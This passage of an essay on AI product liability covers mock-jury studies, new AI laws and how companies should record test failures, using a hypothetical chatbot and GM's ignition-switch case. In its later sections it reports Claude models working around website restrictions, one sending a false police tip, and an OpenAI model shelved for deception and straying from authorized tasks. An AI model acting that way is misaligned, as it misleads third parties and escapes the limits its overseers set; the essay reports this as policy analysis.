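Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people would adjust their findings to get around rules that cut off a victim's compensation at a certain level of fault, or make one defendant pay for another. Participants rarely did so. They moved the fault across the threshold in 10 of 258 judgments under such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without a cutoff. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, while giving the same reasons as before.

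The researchers propose that careless companies and careless users of AI should each be liable for the other's share of the damages, so that a victim can collect in full from whichever has the money. This rule could have made Tesla pay McGee's share as well as its own. It would not help when jurors shift blame from the AI to the victim.

The study randomly assigned only the pair of cases and the liability rule, not what the company knew, so it can't show whether a document like the tester's report would lead jurors to put the AI's share of the blame on the company. An experiment testing this would be useful, because plaintiffs in real trials will use such documents to argue that the AI's failure was the company's own decision.

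Other research on blame and AI has mixed results. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human driver and an automated system shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. Franklin and colleagues, whose work Nguyen and colleagues also review, found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. A juror could therefore consider the user partly to blame and still want the company to pay most of the damages.

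The closest experiment to a trial over ignored warnings is about doctors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a suit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI system's correct finding than when the radiologist had worked without AI. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms weakened this effect.

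A company accused of ignoring its own software's flags might try the same defense. Suppose the chatbot company's software flagged 20,000 conversations a month, and three of them ended in serious injury. That is about 6,700 flags for every injury, which jurors wouldn't know if they heard only about the flag on this user's conversation. The figure would be a good reason not to call the police about every flagged user, but it wouldn't justify letting the chatbot continue those conversations unchanged.

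## How AI companies record foreseeable failures

The figure of 20,000 flags a month and the head of product's reason for leaving out the filter can help the chatbot company only if somebody wrote them down before the lawsuit. Staff have to decide what to record before they know whether anyone will be harmed, knowing that a jury may one day read their words. New AI laws settle less about what to record than they might seem to.

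### What the law requires companies to write down

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They can include this summary in a system card. A developer that redacts these documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

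None of this would require the invented company to publish the tester's finding. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a mass-casualty weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. If one in 200 harmful replies led to a serious injury, the chatbot would seriously injure about 72 people in two years, but each in a separate incident.

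New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has happened or learn facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its determination, much as constructive knowledge prevents it from benefiting from ignorance.

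Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when the developer breaks its own published framework. The penalty gives the framework legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Injured people can't sue under the Act, though it leaves their other legal claims intact. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up an enforcement team in November. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

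The European Union's AI Act requires more detailed records, mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers of these systems must document foreseeable risks and testing methods, and keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. The deadline for the main list of high-risk uses is now December 2, 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

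A general chatbot probably isn't on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, but companies that develop general-purpose models must already document their tests and results for regulators. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. One person's death can count as a serious incident under the Act, so a company might have to report a case in Europe that it wouldn't have to report in California or New York.

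The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is more likely to bring the tester's report before a court. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm. An injured person who shows that a claim is plausible can get a court order for relevant evidence the company holds, as long as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so providing raw logs might not be enough.

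The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Claimants who face excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation because the technology is complex also get a presumption on that point if they show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

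The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

### Whether to test

The disclosure rule covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never tested its chatbot has no test results to withhold. Taylor based his argument for a privilege on a similar problem. In his example, a company skips a test that would save it 40 after costs, because the results would raise its chance of paying punitive damages of 100 from zero to 50%.

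That argument assumes that a company that doesn't test has no chance of paying punitive damages, but some courts have punished companies for testing too little. If the chance were 15%, testing would raise it by only 35 percentage points. The expected cost of that increase is 35, less than the 40 the test saves, so the company should test.

The example also assumes that the company pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose it pays for only a tenth, because few victims sue. The expected saving from the test then falls from 50 to 5, which is less than the 10 that the test costs, so the company has no financial reason to test even if juries could never see the results. Too little liability can therefore also discourage testing.

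Several legal rules address companies that prefer not to know about a risk, including the expert standard and the rule on willful blindness. Under the EU directive, the company has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company that could have simulated 10,000 conversations would have trouble proving this about the defect the tester found.

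These answers work less well for dangers that only the company could find, such as the effect of months of daily conversation with one particular model. California has refused to recognize a separate duty of long-term testing, and a company that never thought to pay for such a test isn't willfully blind, so its ignorance would still protect it against punitive damages there.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts could rely less on records by examining how an AI system works. Courts would treat its safety features as evidence of its makers' care and its ability to predict consequences as evidence of their foresight. Using safety features this way is sensible, since jurors can see that a chatbot has no filter even if nobody wrote about one. The inference about foresight is weaker, because a chatbot may be able to describe how a cruel reply could hurt someone even if nobody at the company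 had considered it.

The evidence that liability stops companies from testing is still mostly anecdotal. AI companies have kept publishing evaluations while dozens of lawsuits are pending, which counts against the claim that liability stops testing altogether. But they have commercial reasons to publish and can choose which tests to run. Fear of lawsuits probably affects what staff write and which harms they look for more than whether they test at all.

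### Rates or adjectives

General Motors is an example of how fear of lawsuits can affect what a company records. In the early 2000s, GM put an ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars that could slip from "run" to "off" while someone was driving. The car lost power, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM staff classified this as a customer convenience problem. Viscusi reports that in 2005 an engineering manager estimated that changing the switch would cost 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for machinery, and that in 2007 GM estimated a recall would cost $100 million. The law required GM to notify NHTSA, the car safety regulator, within five days of identifying a safety defect, but GM didn't do so until February 2014.

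NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum, and published a confidential GM memo with the settlement. The memo told staff to avoid "judgment words", including "defect", "failure", "dangerous", "serious", "problem" and "safety". A second list of more colorful examples included "deathtrap", "Titanic", "you're toast" and "powder keg", the phrase that hurt the maker of the flammable pajamas. A related memo, for people who drove company vehicles, discouraged comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". Under this guidance, the tester at the chatbot company could not have written that it was "one bad night away from a headline" or used the term "failure rate".

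Part of GM's advice is reasonable. Colorful phrases are imprecise, jurors remember them, and the person who wrote one may have meant little by it. GM also told staff to record engineering results and facts. But its list of words to avoid included "safety" as well as "Titanic", and an engineer who can't use the word "safety" will struggle to explain why a car that shuts off on a highway is more than an inconvenience.

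Viscusi suggests this suppression may explain the "convenience" label. The dates don't fit well, because news reports traced the word list to 2008, about three years after GM began treating the switch as a convenience issue. He also thinks fear of litigation helped create GM's lax safety culture, after juries had punished the company for its earlier risk analyses. He calls this a "reasonable hypothesis" but says nobody knows whether it is true. Cost pressure and poor communication between departments could have produced the same culture.

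Other gaps in the record did more obvious damage. A GM-commissioned investigation found that an engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so later investigators couldn't work out why older cars had the problem and newer ones didn't.

GM counted 13 deaths, but its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. GM paid about $595 million through the fund and another $900 million to settle a criminal case. Viscusi calculates that preventing 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million at $9.1 million each, so the $100 million recall was justified. He admits that his estimate uses hindsight, and some of those people died before 2007, so a recall that year could not have saved them. The recall's cost should be compared with the deaths GM should have expected after 2007, but there is no sign that GM ever estimated that number.

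The tester should therefore write "3 in 10,000" rather than "rare". On European medicine leaflets, "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, so the word would be accurate, but a busy manager might take it to mean once in several years. A rate based on three failures looks more precise than it is, which is the best argument for an adjective, but the tester can give the 95% range as well.

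### The reason for releasing

The head of product then has to decide whether to record why she released the chatbot without the filter. If she writes nothing, jurors will probably supply a motive themselves. If she writes a reason, the family's lawyer can show it to the jury. A reason that sounds cold will do the most damage, and people also seem to dislike long deliberation when a life is at stake. Her best protection is a reason she would be willing to defend in public. If she can't write one down, she should probably reconsider the release.

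A company that decides not to release a model also creates a record. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. In a later trial, OpenAI could use the decision as evidence that it takes test results seriously.

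A plaintiff could use a company's record of one model's failures to judge the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and anyone harmed by it would want to see how it did on the tests its predecessor failed. A much better result would help OpenAI. If OpenAI had loosened the threshold for passing between the two models, jurors would want to know who approved the change and why. A company that changes a threshold should record the reason before it sees the next model's results, because a reason written afterwards will look like an excuse.

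### When to involve lawyers

Lawyers can tell the company whether it must report a failure and can stop an engineer from guessing about legal fault. But staff may start writing for the lawyers, or stop writing. Some GM employees told investigators that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. No witness could identify a lawyer who had said so. GM knew from 2010, according to Viscusi, that the ignition switch could lead to punitive damages, but it did not issue a recall for about four years.

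Legal privilege wouldn't protect the failure rate from disclosure. The company should keep an engineering record of the test and the decision, which it expects to disclose, and request legal advice in a separate document. A lawyer can check the engineering record for errors, but shouldn't remove a number because it is unwelcome. If a lawyer suggests a change, the tester should keep her original version.

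### What to publish, and who may talk about it

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

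Nobody appears to have been injured, so these incidents would probably not have triggered a report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Publishing them lets other developers look for the same problem and makes it hard for Anthropic to deny later that it knew. It also gives plaintiffs material to quote. The states suing OpenAI have already quoted that company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face. Companies that publish less may look safer to jurors, at least until discovery.

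Publishing a report doesn't replace telling the people affected. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. A good incident record needs separate dates for the event, its discovery and each notification. With those dates, jurors can tell whether the company took two months to notice, which is a monitoring failure, or noticed at once and waited two months, which may make them suspect concealment.

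A company also has to decide what its staff may tell outsiders. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

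Public information doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control how staff share sensitive material, even with an evaluator it trusts. But the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about what they write, whatever the reason for them. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but it doesn't cover conversations with outside evaluators. A company that uses outside evaluators should agree in writing beforehand what staff may share and through which channel, so that any later dispute is about a rule everyone had seen.

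### Protecting honest records

Viscusi would let only the company show jurors a properly done risk analysis, and Taylor would keep safety reviews out of court. Both proposals would encourage companies to put more in writing. But they would also hide from jurors the documents that best show what a company knew, even when the company did the analysis and ignored it.

Some existing laws give narrower protection. Parties to a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but they can often use the facts its investigators collect. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send confidential reports on medical errors to patient safety organizations, while the patient's lawyers can still get the original medical record. A similar rule for AI companies could protect reviews that staff write after an incident and still let jurors see the original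 test results. Companies would be tempted to save their candid remarks for the protected reviews, so the rule would have to cover only those reviews and not release decisions.

Another approach is to make it more expensive for companies to stay silent about risks. Viscusi proposes regulatory penalties of $9.1 million for each expected death, which would have made GM's fine at least $118 million. The EU directive's presumption of a defect has a similar effect. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among European lawmakers over whether to go further by reviving separate rules on AI liability, which the European Commission dropped in 2025. A Green member of the European Parliament argued for the rules.

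In one of Viscusi's experiments, a company that explained how similar analyses had made its cars safer faced no higher awards than one that had done no analysis. Defense lawyers can offer that explanation without any change in the law, provided the company did use its analyses to improve safety.

### Two records of the same finding

Suppose the chatbot company had to enter the tester's finding in its release file. Someone might write this:

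> Crisis conversations performed well overall. We saw a few edge cases where the tone was off. The team is aware of the issue, is comfortable with the remaining risk and will keep monitoring.

Nothing in it is clearly false, but a reader can't tell what "a few" means, who was comfortable or what would change anyone's mind. A more honest record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | Release version of March 9, standard settings. 10,000 simulated conversations in English, up to 20 messages each, with a second AI model playing a user in crisis. |
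| Definition of harmful | The reply encourages self-harm or mocks the user's distress. Two people read every reply that our software marked as possibly harmful, and 500 others. |
| Result | 3 harmful replies in 10,000 conversations. The 95% range is 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. |
| Expected monthly harm | About 600 harmful replies in 2 million crisis conversations (range 120 to 1,750). We don't know how many would lead to serious injury. If 1 in 200 does, expect 3 injuries a month; if 1 in 10,000, about one every 17 months. |
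| Not tested | Longer conversations, other languages, users under 18. |
| Decision | Release on April 6 without the current filter. Show a crisis line number in every such conversation. Build a narrower filter by June 1. |
| Reason | The filter caught two of the three harmful replies but also blocked one good conversation in ten, or about 200,000 a month. We think this would leave more people without help than it protects. Its cost did not decide the matter. |
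| Disagreement | The tester recommends launching with the filter. |
| Owner | Head of product. |
| Review date | May 4, or immediately if a user is seriously hurt or real conversations show more than 5 harmful replies in 10,000. |

The entry about cost belongs in the record only if it is true. The record also shows that the decision is weak, because the company is about to release a product without knowing whether to expect three serious injuries a month or fewer than one a year. Someone who read that might decide to find out before the release. The main reason to write a record this way is to prompt that kind of reconsideration, which is useful even if there is never a trial.

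### How each side would use them

With the vague record, the company's lawyer would argue that staff saw a problem of tone and did not know anyone could be hurt. The family's lawyer would point to the words "the team is aware" and ask the head of product how many "a few" was. She would have to answer under oath, and the number would probably be in the simulation logs anyway. She would also have to explain her reasons from memory, perhaps years later, to jurors who know that a user came to harm.

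With the detailed record, the family's lawyer has nearly everything needed to prove actual knowledge. Jurors would see the estimate of 600 harmful replies a month, the warning about possible injuries and the tester's objection, all dated before the release. The company would struggle to deny that the harm was foreseeable. Its lawyer would instead defend the decision as reasonable, citing the crisis line, the work on a better filter and the review date to argue that nobody consciously disregarded the danger. That argument would fail if May 4 passed without a review.

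Some of these predictions have experiments behind them, and others are inference from how trials work.

| Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|
| If the record gives no reason for the release, jurors will supply a motive. | Experiment, on a murder case. That they would choose money is inference. |
| The estimate of 3 in 10,000 will reduce hindsight bias. | Experiments in which an expert stated the risk. The effect of a company's own estimate is inference. |
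| Putting a dollar value on each life would raise the award. | Viscusi's experiment, with no defense lawyer and no deliberation. |
| Jurors will punish an analysis that the company never used more heavily than no analysis. | The same research: median awards of $3 million and $1 million. |
| "600 a month" will sound worse than "0.03%". | Partly experiment, on charts that show only the people affected. |
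| Jurors will take "edge cases" as a cover-up. | Inference. |
| A missed review date will look worse than no review date. | Inference. |
| The detailed record will make compensation more likely and punitive damages less likely. | Inference. |

The last prediction matters most to a company choosing between the two records, and it could be wrong. Jurors might be angrier at people who calculated the harm and went ahead than at people who never did the calculation, as they seemed to be in the cases against GM and Ford. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the same accident to mock jurors with one record or the other, and varying whether the company kept its review date.
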